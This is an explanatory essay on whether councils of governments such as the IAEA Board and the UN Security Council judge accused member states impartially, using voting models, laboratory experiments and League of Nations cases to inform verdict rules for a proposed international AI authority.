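# Can councils of states judge their own members impartially? The evidence, and what it means for an international AI authority

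## What an impartial verdict is, and who delivers it

Under many treaties, governments decide whether another government has broken the rules. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-backed body that inspects nuclear programmes, the Board of Governors, a council of 35 governments, makes this decision. On 12 June 2025 the Board voted on whether Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, which requires it to account for its nuclear material and let inspectors check the account. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared, and after years of questions Iran had not given them an explanation they found satisfactory. According to UN Geneva (2025), 19 governments voted to find Iran in breach, three voted against and 11 abstained. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had proposed the resolution. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it,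 according to a Reuters report in Ky Free Press.

The Board had delivered a verdict, meaning a formal decision by an international body that a state did or did not break a rule. Most of the larger states that voted already had dealings with Iran. Russia and China are its allies. *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025) names the 19 governments that voted in favour, and ten of them belong to NATO, the military alliance that includes the United States. None of this settles whether the verdict was fair, because governments could have voted this way after reading the inspectors' file honestly or without reading it at all.

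### Impartial, accurate, and seen to be fair

A government judges impartially if it would decide the same way on the same facts, whichever state was accused. The United States' vote against Iran was partial if it would have abstained in the case of an ally with the same uranium traces and the same unsatisfactory answers. Likewise, if Russia would have voted to condemn Ukraine on the same evidence, its decision not to condemn Iran was partial.

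The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) quotes a more general definition from the philosopher Bernard Gert, under which an agent is impartial in a given respect and toward a given group if its actions aren't influenced by which members of the group gain or lose. A government can be even-handed between two distant states and still be lenient with its neighbour, so it makes little sense to ask whether a government is impartial without saying between whom and in what respect.

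When names are exchanged, a state's legal status has to count as one of the facts, because treaties often treat their members unequally on purpose. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, allows five states, including France, to hold nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members. Anyone who replaces Iran's name with France's must therefore also give France Iran's legal status, or the comparison is meaningless. Brad Hooker's account, discussed in the same encyclopedia entry, allows for this. He holds that someone applies a rule with partiality when favouritism interferes with the distinctions that the rule makes decisive. Judges can therefore apply an unequal treaty impartially, whether or not the treaty was a fair bargain to begin with.

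A good verdict has to follow the facts as well as be impartial, because an impartial judge can still misread the evidence. A hostile judge can also be right by luck, since a rival that would condemn the accused on any evidence will also condemn it when it is guilty. In the encyclopedia's example, a parent who has promised an heirloom to one son flips a coin between the two. The coin favours neither son, but most people would still say that the parent did wrong. A council that tossed coins would pass the test of exchanged names, and so would a council that never convicted anybody. The second case is a real possibility, because a body in which any member can stop a decision may well treat all its members alike by condemning none of them.

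The appearance of fairness is a third thing. When the Board voted on Iran again in September 2026, Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "political tool", and two days earlier his mission had accused the agency of "politically influenced reporting", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The Board had praised the same staff as "professional, independent and impartial" in its June 2025 resolution (IAEA, 2025). Both statements are weak evidence, since the accused made one and the majority that relied on the staff's work made the other. Appearances still have practical effects, because inspectors need the cooperation of the state they inspect, and a government that can plausibly tell its public that the judges were its enemies probably suffers less for refusing.

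### Judging one's own cause

The plainest case of partiality is judging one's own case, which an old legal maxim forbids. The rule disqualifies anyone who is a party to the case, without requiring proof of bias. A party that votes has a reason to favor itself whatever the evidence, and outsiders cannot tell whether it resisted that temptation.

The maxim developed for individual judges, and it is less obvious that it binds governments. In 1925 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that it did. The Council of the League of Nations had to settle the frontier between Turkey and Iraq, with Britain arguing against Turkey. The Court's opinion of 21 November, which appears in the case report *Interpretation of the Treaty of Lausanne* (1929), dealt with whether the Council had to be unanimous and whether the interested parties' votes counted. The Court relied on the "well-known rule that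 no one can be judge in his own suit". The Council adopted the opinion, and The Spectator (1925) wrote that the parties would of course have no vote, although Lord Curzon had earlier assured the Turkish delegates that they would.

Not everyone accepts extending the maxim from persons to states. A critic writing on Völkerrechtsblog calls the Court's appeal to it absurd, and objects that the Court relied on a League procedure for non-binding recommendations to settle how the Council should reach a binding decision. The criticism has some merit, because a state that accepts a council's authority may have done so expecting to have a vote there, and taking the vote away afterwards changes the terms it agreed to.

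The larger weakness of the maxim is that it reaches only the parties, meaning the state that complains and the state it accuses. A stake is anything a voting state gains or loses by the verdict, and states can have one without being a party:

- **A party's stake.** A government closes its airspace to a neighbour's airliners, and then takes its usual seat on the council that hears the neighbour's complaint.
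- **The stake of a friend or rival.** A foreign ministry receives the file on the accused in the week when its own defence ministry hopes to sign an arms contract with that state. A rival has the opposite reason to care.
- **Fear of the precedent.** A government that keeps inspectors out of one of its own military bases reads a draft finding against a state it hardly knows, and notices that the same wording would fit its own case.

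The September 2026 vote on Iran involved both friends and rivals of Iran. The United States co-sponsored the resolution while it was at war with Iran (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). The American ambassador to the UN alleged that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025 (The National, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). Fear of setting a precedent is much harder to detect than friendship or rivalry, because it does not show up in alliance treaties or trade figures. It can push a government toward leniency or, if the government expects to be the next victim, toward severity.

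### Who decides

The IAEA Board is a political council, a body whose voters are governments acting on instructions from their capitals. So is the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose 36 member states settle disputes under the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. In a judgment on that Council, the International Court of Justice (ICJ 2020) observed that the Council's members are designated representatives of states, whereas a judicial body consists of individuals who act independently and in their personal capacity. The Council can settle disputes, but that does not make it a court. An ambassador on such a council who votes for the national interest commits no misconduct, because the job is to vote on instructions.

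A secretariat is the permanent staff of an international body, who gather and assess facts but do not vote. In June 2025, for example, the IAEA's Board acted on a report that the agency's staff had sent to members on 31 May. Such staff serve the organisation and, unlike states, have no ally to protect or arms contract to sign. But they can still come under pressure, because they depend on governments for their budget and for access to the sites they inspect.

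In a court, individuals decide cases under rules meant to cut their ties to governments. The *Statute of the Permanent Court of International Justice* (Refworld) barred judges from holding any political or administrative post. It also barred them from sitting in a case in which they had already acted as counsel for a party, or as a member of another court or a commission of enquiry. Only the other judges, by unanimous opinion, could remove a judge, whereas a government can recall its ambassador at any time.

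Treaties can also combine these deciders. Under the Chicago Convention, the ICAO Council, which is made up of governments, decides first, and the losing state may appeal to a court or to arbitrators.

### Who can block a finding

Decision rules look like procedural detail. For the accused, they determine how many friends it needs.

| Rule | When a finding passes | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
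| Simple majority | More members vote for it than against it | Half of those voting |
| Qualified majority | A larger fixed share, often two-thirds, votes for it | A minority of just over one-third |
| Consensus | No member objects | Any member, including the accused if it has a seat |
| Veto | Enough members vote for it and no holder of a veto votes against | Any one holder of a veto |
| Reverse consensus | It stands unless every member votes to reject it | Only all the members together; the state that won can save it alone |

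The outcome of a majority vote can depend on whether the rule counts votes cast or all seats. In June 2025 the finding against Iran received 19 of the 22 votes cast for or against (86 per cent), but the Board has 35 seats, so this was only 54 per cent of them. If the Board had needed two-thirds of all its seats, the finding would have failed, and the 23 votes of September 2026 would have been one too few. Under such a rule an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so a government can shield a friend without saying so.

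Consensus carries prestige, and states that lose a vote often point to its absence. After the September 2026 vote, Iran's mission complained that the Board had acted "nonconsensually", according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. But if the Board had required full consensus, either Russia or China could have blocked the resolution alone.

Russia and China can each veto UN Security Council resolutions in any case. The Council's five permanent members are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and a resolution fails if any of them votes against it (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026).

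Recusal, a rule that a party may not vote on its own case, can accompany any of these. The Chicago Convention applies one to the ICAO Council. The UN Charter has a narrower version, obligatory abstention, which Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* describes as largely ignored. The effect of recusal depends on the rule it accompanies. In a council of 35 that decides by simple majority, it removes one vote from each side and will rarely change the result. It may be decisive where the accused could otherwise block the finding alone, by a veto or by an objection under consensus, but an ally with the same power can still block it.

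Reverse consensus deals with that problem by making the finding the default. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a similar rule, the "snapback" clause. JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* describes the clause as meant to bring UN sanctions back automatically if Iran broke the deal, so that no Council member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany invoked it in 2025. Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions are in force, because they say the Europeans had no right to invoke the clause. The clause removed their veto over the sanctions, and the dispute shifted to whether it had been validly invoked.

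### Four steps to a verdict

In practice, a verdict takes several steps. Somebody opens an inquiry, somebody establishes the facts, and then a body declares a violation. Another body may choose the remedy. A stake in the outcome can distort each step separately.

The IAEA's inquiry into Iran began in 2018 and at first covered three locations, according to USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*. At the opening step of an inquiry, a friend of the accused can try to keep the complaint off the agenda. A rival can more subtly press for an inquiry into one state while another with an equally suspicious record goes unexamined. Every later step may then be fair, but the outcome still depends on which state was chosen for investigation.

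States can also obstruct fact-finding about their own conduct. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend the mandate of a UN panel of experts that tracked breaches of the sanctions on Iran. The vote was 11 in favour and two against, with two abstentions, according to Massoud's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). The panel would have examined the kind of arms transfers that the American ambassador attributed to Russia. If he was right, Russia stopped an investigation into its own conduct. However, the United States was at war with Iran, and Russia defended the veto as resistance to an unlawful course. An accused state can also obstruct fact-finding without a vote, by keeping inspectors out. Iran has done so at the sites that Israel and the United States bombed, and its ambassador says that the strikes made safe access there "materially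 impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

The Board declared Iran in violation on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began its bombing. It did not report Iran to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions, until 9 September 2026, when it passed a separate resolution by 23 votes to three, with Russia, China and Niger opposed. Russia and China, both allies of Iran, were outvoted in the Board but can veto sanctions in the Security Council, and press reports treated new sanctions as unlikely for that reason. Under the Chicago Convention, by contrast, the ICAO Council judges the dispute, and the Assembly of all members suspends the voting rights of a state in default.

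A government must win at all four steps of a verdict to punish an innocent rival, but at only one to protect a guilty friend. Adding steps therefore makes the innocent safer, but also makes it easier for a well-connected violator to escape.

Proposals for an international AI authority face the same difficulty. Such a body would set limits on advanced AI development and decide whether a state had broken them. Few states can build the most advanced systems, so the accused in a serious case would probably be a powerful member with allies, customers and rivals among its judges. Anyone drafting an agreement to create the authority has to decide who votes on whether a state broke the limits and who can block the finding.

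## What models and laboratory tests of committee voting predict

Elementary probability gives a rough idea of how many partisan votes a council can have and still usually reach the right verdict, and of the mistakes it makes when there are more. On a council of fifteen, one ally of the accused who always votes against the evidence will rarely change the verdict, but five such allies can often change it.

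### The jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a group that votes by majority reaches the right answer. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, such as guilty or innocent, and voters who each have the same probability of picking the right one. If that probability is above one half, a group of three is right more often than one person, a group of five more often still, and the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows. If it is below one half, adding voters makes a correct majority less likely, and a large group is almost always wrong.

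If each of n voters has a chance p of being right, the chance that at least k of them are right is the sum, for every j from k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j voters out of n. If p is 70 per cent, a majority of three is right about 78 per cent of the time, a majority of fifteen about 95 per cent, and a majority of 35, the size of the IAEA Board, more than 99 per cent. If p is 40 per cent, a majority of fifteen is right 21 per cent of the time.

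The theorem assumes first that voters are independent, so that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely, and second that each voter wants the correct verdict and votes for whatever its own evidence indicates. Neither assumption describes a political council very well, but relaxing them one at a time shows how much each one matters.

### Adding allies and rivals

Suppose a council of fifteen governments needs eight votes to convict. If all fifteen judge honestly and each is right 70 per cent of the time, they convict a guilty state about 95 per cent of the time and an innocent one about 5 per cent. The 70 per cent is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how often governments read such evidence correctly, so how these rates change under different assumptions matters more than the rates themselves.

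If the accused has five allies who always vote to acquit and three rivals who always vote to convict, only seven members still judge on the evidence. The rivals supply three of the eight votes needed to convict, so five of the seven must find against the accused. The chance of convicting the guilty falls to about 65 per cent, and the chance of convicting the innocent falls to about 3 per cent. With four allies and four rivals, only four of the seven must find against the accused, and the chances are about 87 per cent for the guilty and 13 per cent for the innocent.

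The table adds a council with more rivals than allies, and a stricter rule under which ten of the fifteen must vote to convict.

| Council | Guilty convicted, 8 votes needed | Innocent convicted, 8 votes needed | Guilty convicted, 10 votes needed | Innocent convicted, 10 votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 honest members | 95% | 5% | 72% | 0.4% |
| 5 allies, 3 rivals, 7 honest | 65% | 3% | 8% | 0.02% |
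| 4 allies, 4 rivals, 7 honest | 87% | 13% | 33% | 0.4% |
| 3 allies, 5 rivals, 7 honest | 97% | 35% | 65% | 3% |

An uneven bias mainly produces one kind of error. The council with two more allies than rivals lets a third of the guilty go and almost never condemns the innocent, while the one with two more rivals than allies does the reverse. Equal numbers of allies and rivals cancel each other out, but a council of fifteen is then only as accurate as one of seven.

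The two-thirds rule protects an accused state well against a hostile council, but it works very badly in a friendly one. A guilty state with five allies and three rivals on the council escapes 92 per cent of the time.

If the council excluded all eight partisans and let a majority of the other seven decide, it would do exactly as well as the balanced council, convicting 87 per cent of guilty states and 13 per cent of innocent ones. For an accused state with five allies and three rivals, exclusion would raise the chance of conviction from 65 to 87 per cent if the state were guilty and from 3 to 13 per cent if it were innocent. If guilty and innocent states came before the council equally often, the share of wrong verdicts would fall from about 19 to about 13 per cent. Most people would call that an improvement, but someone who thinks it far worse to condemn an innocent state than to let a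 guilty one go might not.

Real allies are less rigid than these, and how often they vote against the evidence is a matter for the voting records.

### Evidence that everyone shares

When fifteen governments read the same report, they share one piece of evidence rather than having fifteen independent ones. The IAEA Board had a single staff report before it when it voted in June 2025, and governments without satellites or large intelligence services had little other evidence.

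Suppose that such a report points to the truth 90 per cent of the time, and that each of fifteen honest members reads it correctly 70 per cent of the time. They would convict a guilty state about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent if the report were always right. Adding members would help a little, but could never raise the rate above 90 per cent, because a wrong report would mislead most of them. Once a council has a dozen or so honest members, better inspectors would therefore improve its verdicts more than extra members would.

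### When one member can block

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) argues that a unanimity rule may convict many of the innocent, as well as letting many of the guilty go, if jurors vote strategically. Strategic jurors consider when their own vote would matter. The paper disputes the common assumption that unanimity protects the innocent, which most people hold while accepting that it lets some of the guilty go.

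Under unanimity, a member of our council changes the result only if the other fourteen all vote to convict. Suppose one member's evidence suggests innocence, and the others each vote on their own independent evidence. That member's vote then matters only if all fourteen others saw signs of guilt. If guilt and innocence were equally likely at the start, the odds of guilt in that case are (7/3)^13, or about 60,000 to one, even after allowing for the member's own contrary evidence. The member should therefore vote to convict. But if every member votes to convict regardless of its evidence, a unanimous vote contains no information about guilt, and this reasoning no longer holds.

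The equilibrium lies in between, and members who see signs of innocence vote to convict some of the time. If members think the two errors equally bad, the model's formula puts this rate at 86 per cent for a council of fifteen. The council then convicts about 52 per cent of the guilty and 21 per cent of the innocent. A simple majority does better on both counts, convicting 95 per cent of the guilty and 5 per cent of the innocent. Adding members does not help, since by the same formula a group of three convicts about 14 per cent of the innocent and a very large group about 23 per cent.

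The result assumes that members want to reach the correct verdict. If an ally of the accused can block a finding alone, it will, and the council will never convict, however the other fourteen members reason about pivotal votes. For a political council that decides by consensus, paralysis is therefore a much greater concern than wrongful conviction through strategic voting.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Students in groups of three or six had to guess whether the experimenters had chosen a jar of mostly red balls or one of mostly blue. Each student privately drew a ball that indicated the right jar 70 per cent of the time, and all earned more if the group guessed correctly. Some groups decided by majority. In others, one colour won only if everyone voted for it, as when a jury must be unanimous to convict. Some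 groups also took a non-binding straw poll first.

Under unanimity without a poll, the theory predicts that students who drew the "innocent" colour will vote to convict 31 per cent of the time in groups of three and 65 per cent in groups of six. The students did so between 30 and 50 per cent of the time, so many had evidently worked out the logic or sensed it. Contrary to the theory, but in line with the older intuition about unanimity, the groups reached fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, and larger groups reached fewer than smaller ones. One person who votes cautiously or presses the wrong button is enough to prevent a unanimous conviction, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person.

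*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) replies to Feddersen and Pesendorfer that honest voting can be an equilibrium if jurors communicate first, or if a deadlock leads to a new trial, and that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. The new-trial version fits councils poorly because a blocked finding usually amounts to an acquittal in practice, though the accusers may try again at a later meeting.

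Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, ran a similar jar experiment with groups of nine. The groups decided by simple majority, two-thirds or unanimity, and payments were set so that in some groups everybody wanted the right answer and in others members' interests conflicted. Without discussion, the three rules produced clearly different outcomes, in the directions theory predicts. When subjects could exchange messages before voting, the differences shrank considerably and the groups decided better under every rule. Subjects mostly wrote to the whole group and truthfully reported what they had drawn.

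When experimenters made subjects pay to communicate, differences between the voting rules reappeared. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, models a committee that chooses at each date between voting and collecting more information. In this model, rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, and impatient members do more harm under majority rule. This is a reasonable argument for consensus when members are looking for the right answer, but a member that has already decided to protect the accused can use the same delay to keep the case from being decided.

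### Trading votes between cases

All these models treat one case at a time. Governments on a standing council meet again and again, and they can trade.

Suppose five of the fifteen governments each have one friend that will come before the council this year, and otherwise judge honestly. If each protects only its own friend, each friend's case has one government committed to acquittal and fourteen honest judges, and the council convicts a guilty state about 91 per cent of the time. If the five agree to acquit one another's friends, each case has five governments committed to acquittal and ten honest judges, and the conviction rate drops to 38 per cent. In any single case, four of the five have no visible tie to the accused, so a recusal rule would not exclude them and a statistical study that looked only at alliances would not detect them.

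Economists have modelled vote trading and tested it in the laboratory, with mixed results. When the leaders of two groups arranged the trades, people did better on average than without trading. When individuals traded anonymously in a market, the minority won too often, and trading could leave the group worse off. Trading can help because voters who care a lot about an issue gain influence from those who care little. That is a sensible way to choose between policies, but how strongly a government cares about a friendly state has no bearing on whether that state broke the rules.

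### Whether states will obey a majority

In an ordinary jury model, the verdict takes effect once the votes are in. A council of states usually has no police to enforce its decisions, so an outvoted government can refuse to comply. Maggi and Morelli (2003) asked which voting rules governments would follow without being forced to, in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*.

Their members face an endless series of proposals for joint action. An action brings every member a benefit B, but only if all take part. Taking part costs each member either less than B, in which case it is in favour, or more than B, in which case it is against. Nobody knows in advance which side of a future issue it will be on. If some outside power enforced the votes, the best rule would normally be a majority of some size, because the gains to the winners exceed the losses to the outvoted. Without enforcement,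 an outvoted member complies only if

cost − B ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × U.

The left side is what the member saves by refusing today, and the right side is what it would lose, since a refusal ends cooperation for good. U is the member's average gain from each future decision under the rule, and δ, the discount factor, is the weight it gives to the next decision relative to the present one.

An example with fifteen members shows how demanding this is. Suppose B is 1 and each member's cost is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, independently of the others. The best threshold is then eight votes. An outvoted member saves 0.5 by refusing to comply, but an average future decision is worth only about 0.05 to it, because many proposals fail and it will be outvoted on some that pass. It therefore complies only if δ is at least about 0.91. If refusing would save it ten times as much in one exceptional case,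 with ordinary business to follow, δ must be at least about 0.99.

If members care less about the future than this, Maggi and Morelli find that unanimity is the best rule that can survive. A threshold between majority and unanimity, such as two-thirds, does not help, because an outvoted member gains just as much by refusing to go along whether it lost by one vote or by five. They also find that members with more similar preferences can sustain majority rule more easily, since cooperation benefits them more. For an organisation that handles both sensitive and technical issues, the best workable arrangement may be unanimity on the sensitive ones and majority rule on the technical ones. They give the example of the European Union, which kept unanimity for foreign policy and the admission of new members.

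How far this carries over to verdicts is debatable. The model has no guilty or innocent states, only proposals that members like or dislike. A council can also declare a violation without the accused's cooperation, although it needs the cooperation of the accused or its trading partners to act on the violation. The veil of ignorance assumption is a bigger problem. If a rule concerns a weapon that only three states can build, everybody knows from the start that those three are the ones who will be accused. They therefore have less to gain from obeying majorities than the model assumes, and the other members have more to gain from voting against them.

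Caro-Burnett's *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (2020) studies a related problem and finds that the best self-enforcing arrangement amounts to giving members voting weights. For some parameter values, these weights resemble the UN's actual distribution of voting power. On that reading, unequal votes may be needed to keep certain members in the organisation, which is a reason to have them but hardly evidence that they produce accurate verdicts.

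### When a biased adviser is believable

In the models discussed so far, a biased member adds nothing to the council's judgment. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, gives a reason to listen to one. He studies mediation between two states that may go to war because neither knows whether the other would fight. A mediator tells one of them to make a concession because its opponent is not bluffing.

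If the mediator has no preference about the dispute and only wants to prevent a war, it has reason to give this warning even if it is false. The state hearing the warning knows this and discounts it. A mediator on that state's side would want it to hold out against a bluff, so the state can believe its advice to concede. Kydd discusses the Falklands crisis of 1982, when a mediator tried to persuade Argentina to give way by warning that Britain would fight. Argentina did not, and Britain fought.

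The same reasoning applies to votes. If an ally votes to convict its friend 20 per cent of the time when the friend is guilty and 1 per cent when the friend is innocent, its vote to convict multiplies the odds of guilt by twenty. A vote to convict from an honest member who is right 70 per cent of the time multiplies them by only 2.3. The ally's vote to acquit barely changes the odds. An ally that never votes to convict its friend gives the council no information, and an ally paid to vote against its friend would mislead it.

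Kydd's argument also gives a reason to doubt the staff of international bodies, whom people usually trust because they don't take sides. Inspectors who wanted above all to avoid a confrontation would have a reason to play down what they found, and governments that suspected this would stop believing their reassurances. Staff can avoid this by caring more about the accuracy of their findings than about the consequences, and by publishing enough evidence for others to check.

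Mediators can also be credible for reasons other than bias. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that mediators from democracies can be credible because their press is more likely to expose a lie. In later models, a mediator's wish to keep a reputation for honesty can outweigh a limited bias, and in some of them peace is more likely with an unbiased third party than with a biased one.

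### Reading the evidence with a side to defend

The partisans in the fifteen-member council know the truth as well as anybody and vote against it. Experiments suggest that many people with a stake in a case fail to see the truth, because their stake affects how they read the file.

Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein describe a series of such experiments in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). They and their colleagues took a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for 100,000 dollars, and assigned students to act as plaintiffs or defendants. Both sides read the same testimony. Each student privately guessed what a judge had awarded, and then the pairs tried to settle, with legal costs rising the longer they took. The plaintiffs guessed about 14,500 dollars higher than the defendants, even though students earned a bonus for guessing close to the judge's award.

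In a later version, some students learned which side they were on before they read the file and others afterwards. Pairs who knew beforehand failed to settle 28 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for pairs who learned afterwards. Most of the bias therefore arose as students read the file. Telling students about the bias did little good, because they expected their opponent to be the biased one, but asking them to write down the weaknesses of their own case cut failures to settle from 35 to 4 per cent.

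Unlike a laboratory, which can analyse uranium samples without knowing which country they came from, a foreign ministry always knows whose file it is reading. It therefore cannot read the case before learning its side, as some of the students did. But it could list its weaknesses, as other students did, and a council could require each member to write down the best evidence against its own position before it votes.

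Group loyalty also affects people who have nothing to gain. In *Parochial Altruism in Humans* (2006), Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr ran an experiment with villagers from two indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea. One person received ten units of money and could share them with a second, who had none. A third person could spend their own money to punish the first, who lost three units for each unit spent. The experimenters varied which group each person came from.

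The third parties punished stinginess much more heavily when the victim came from their own group, whichever group the offender belonged to. People who shared a group with the punisher expected leniency, so they behaved worse. The fifteen-member calculation counts only the friends and enemies of the accused, but these results suggest that the victim's friends matter too. When a violation has an obvious victim, such as a neighbour whose aircraft cannot land, the victim's friends may be the harshest judges. A breach of a reporting duty harms no one in particular, so few governments may care enough to punish it.

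### From students to ambassadors

Most of the subjects in the jury and lawsuit experiments were students who played for small sums, with no career, ally or electorate to consider. Diplomats have more experience and more at stake, and it is not clear whether this makes them more or less biased. Experience alone does not seem to remove the bias. Babcock and Loewenstein report a study of people who negotiated real salaries. Researchers asked the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which nearby districts were comparable to their own, and the union presidents chose districts where average salaries were about 700 dollars a year higher than in those the board presidents chose.

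The jury experiments transfer least well to councils of states. The experimenters paid students when their group answered correctly, or gave them conflicting interests of a known size, whereas an ambassador answers to a government that may not care whether the council is right. Discussion helped the students because they could change their votes after hearing what others knew. An ambassador with fixed instructions has to vote as told, however strong the opposing argument, unless there is time to ask for new instructions. A council is therefore more likely to get the benefit that Goeree and Yariv observed if it circulates its evidence weeks ahead, while governments are still deciding how to vote, than if it relies on debate in the room.

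The lawsuit experiment probably applies more to the officials in the capital who read the file and draft the instructions, because they do roughly what the students did. It cannot show how large the effect is in a ministry. Estimating that requires the decisions of people who judge for a living, such as sports judges, and the votes of governments themselves.

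## Disputes before the League of Nations and the UN Security Council

The League of Nations, founded in 1920, and the United Nations, which replaced it after the Second World War, each had a council of governments to deal with disputes between states. Both founding treaties barred the parties from voting in some of these disputes. The records of the two councils show what this recusal rule achieved when members followed it and how easily they stopped following it.

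### The League's rule

The Covenant, the League's founding treaty, required unanimity for most Council decisions. Article 15 relaxed this rule for serious disputes that the parties had not taken to arbitration. The Council first tried to settle the dispute. If that failed, it published a report with the facts and its recommendations. A majority could issue the report, but it had legal force only if every Council member except the parties agreed to it. All League members then had to refrain from war against a party that followed the recommendations. The Council could also pass a dispute to the Assembly, where every League member had a seat. An Assembly report had legal force only if all the Council's members and a majority of the other League members supported it, again not counting the parties.

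An accused state therefore could not save itself with its own vote, but a single friend on the Council could save it.

The Permanent Court applied the same principle in its 1925 opinion on the frontier between Turkey and Iraq, although the Council was acting under a peace treaty in that case, not under Article 15. The Court advised that the Council's decision had to be unanimous, and that the parties could vote but their votes would not count towards unanimity. In December 1925 the Council gave most of the disputed province of Mosul to Iraq, which Britain governed under a League mandate. Turkey rejected the decision at first, then agreed to the frontier in a treaty with Britain the next year. Britain's vote had not counted, but the governments that decided the dispute sat with Britain on the Council, and Turkey did not belong to the League.

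### Four disputes compared

States instead brought many disputes under Article 11, which let any member raise a threat to peace. Under that article the parties' votes did count, so an accused state with a seat could block a decision.

| Dispute | Stakes among the judges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Åland Islands, 1920–21: Sweden and Finland | No great power was a party or had much to lose | The Council left the islands with Finland, and Sweden complied |
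| Corfu, 1923: Greece and Italy | Italy had a permanent seat, and France was itself occupying German territory | The Council left the settlement to another body, and Greece paid Italy |
| Greek-Bulgarian border, 1925 | No great power was a party or closely allied to one | Greece withdrew its troops and paid Bulgaria |
| Manchuria, 1931–33: China and Japan | Japan had a permanent seat, and Britain and France had colonies and trade in Asia | The Assembly found against Japan, which left the League and kept Manchuria |

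In the Åland case, the League Council sent three individuals, a Belgian, a Swiss and an American, to study whether the islands should belong to Finland or Sweden. The islanders spoke Swedish and most of them wanted to join Sweden, but the three recommended that Finland keep the islands and guarantee the islanders' language. Sweden protested but complied. Its compliance doesn't prove that the verdict was right, because people still disagree about whether the islanders' wishes should have decided the matter.

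Greece was on opposite sides of two similar disputes little more than two years apart, which makes them about the best test in the League's record of whether the Council treated different states alike. In August 1923 gunmen on Greek soil killed Enrico Tellini, an Italian general who was marking the border with Albania. Italy shelled and occupied the Greek island of Corfu. Greece appealed to the Council, but Italy denied its authority in the matter, and the Council left the settlement to the Conference of Ambassadors, a body of the wartime allies on which Italy also sat. The Conference ordered Greece to pay Italy 50 million lire, although nobody had identified the killers. In October 1925 a shooting on the Bulgarian border killed Greek soldiers, and Greek troops invaded Bulgaria. This time the Council demanded a withdrawal and sent a commission of inquiry, and Greece paid about 45,000 pounds.

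In both cases a state seized foreign territory after a killing, but Italy received compensation and Greece had to pay it. Tellini, unlike the victim in the Greek case, was working for the Conference of Ambassadors when he died, but that hardly explains the opposite outcomes. France also had a reason to fear the precedent in 1923, because a ruling against Italy might have applied to the French troops occupying the Ruhr to force Germany to pay reparations.

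The Manchurian case is more favourable to the League's rule. In September 1931 Japanese officers staged an explosion on a railway and used it as a pretext to conquer Manchuria. China appealed under Article 11. In October the Council voted 13 to one to ask Japan to withdraw by a fixed date, but Japan's vote defeated the resolution. In December the Council, with Japan's agreement, appointed a commission under the British peer Lord Lytton, with members from Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the United States. The commission went to Manchuria and reported in 1932 that the Japanese operations had not been legitimate self-defence, and that the new state of Manchukuo had not grown out of a genuine independence movement. It also accepted some of Japan's complaints about China. China had by then invoked Article 15, and in February 1933 the Assembly adopted a report that drew heavily on Lytton's.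 Forty-two members voted for it, Siam abstained, and Japan's vote against it did not count.

Japan was the accused under both articles, and it could block the first decision but not the second. Recusal therefore helped produce a verdict that historians largely accept. However, members knew far more in 1933, and condemning Japan required little of them because the report imposed no sanctions.

Whether states obeyed the League seems to have depended more on their strength than on how fairly it had judged them. Sweden and Greece complied, while Japan ignored the most thorough inquiry of the four. But these are four cases out of several dozen, and governments chose which disputes to bring. France's occupation of the Ruhr, for example, never came before the Council as a dispute. The League probably looks more impartial than it was because the record omits cases that nobody dared to bring.

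### The UN's narrower rule

Many governments blamed the League's failures on a rule that let any Council member block action, according to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026). The UN Charter therefore gave the veto to only five states. Britain and the United States wanted parties to abstain even when the Security Council was considering enforcement, but the Soviet Union objected. Their compromise, agreed at Yalta in February 1945, became Article 27(3). It requires a Council member to abstain only if the answer to all four of these questions is yes:

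1. Is the decision about substance? Procedural decisions, such as adopting the agenda, need only a set number of votes. The veto and the duty to abstain do not apply to them.
2. Does it fall under Chapter VI or Article 52(3)? Under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, the Council can investigate a dispute and recommend terms. Article 52(3) concerns local disputes that regional organisations try to settle.
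3. Is there a dispute? The Charter also speaks of "situations", which may have no parties.
4. Is the Council member a party to that dispute?

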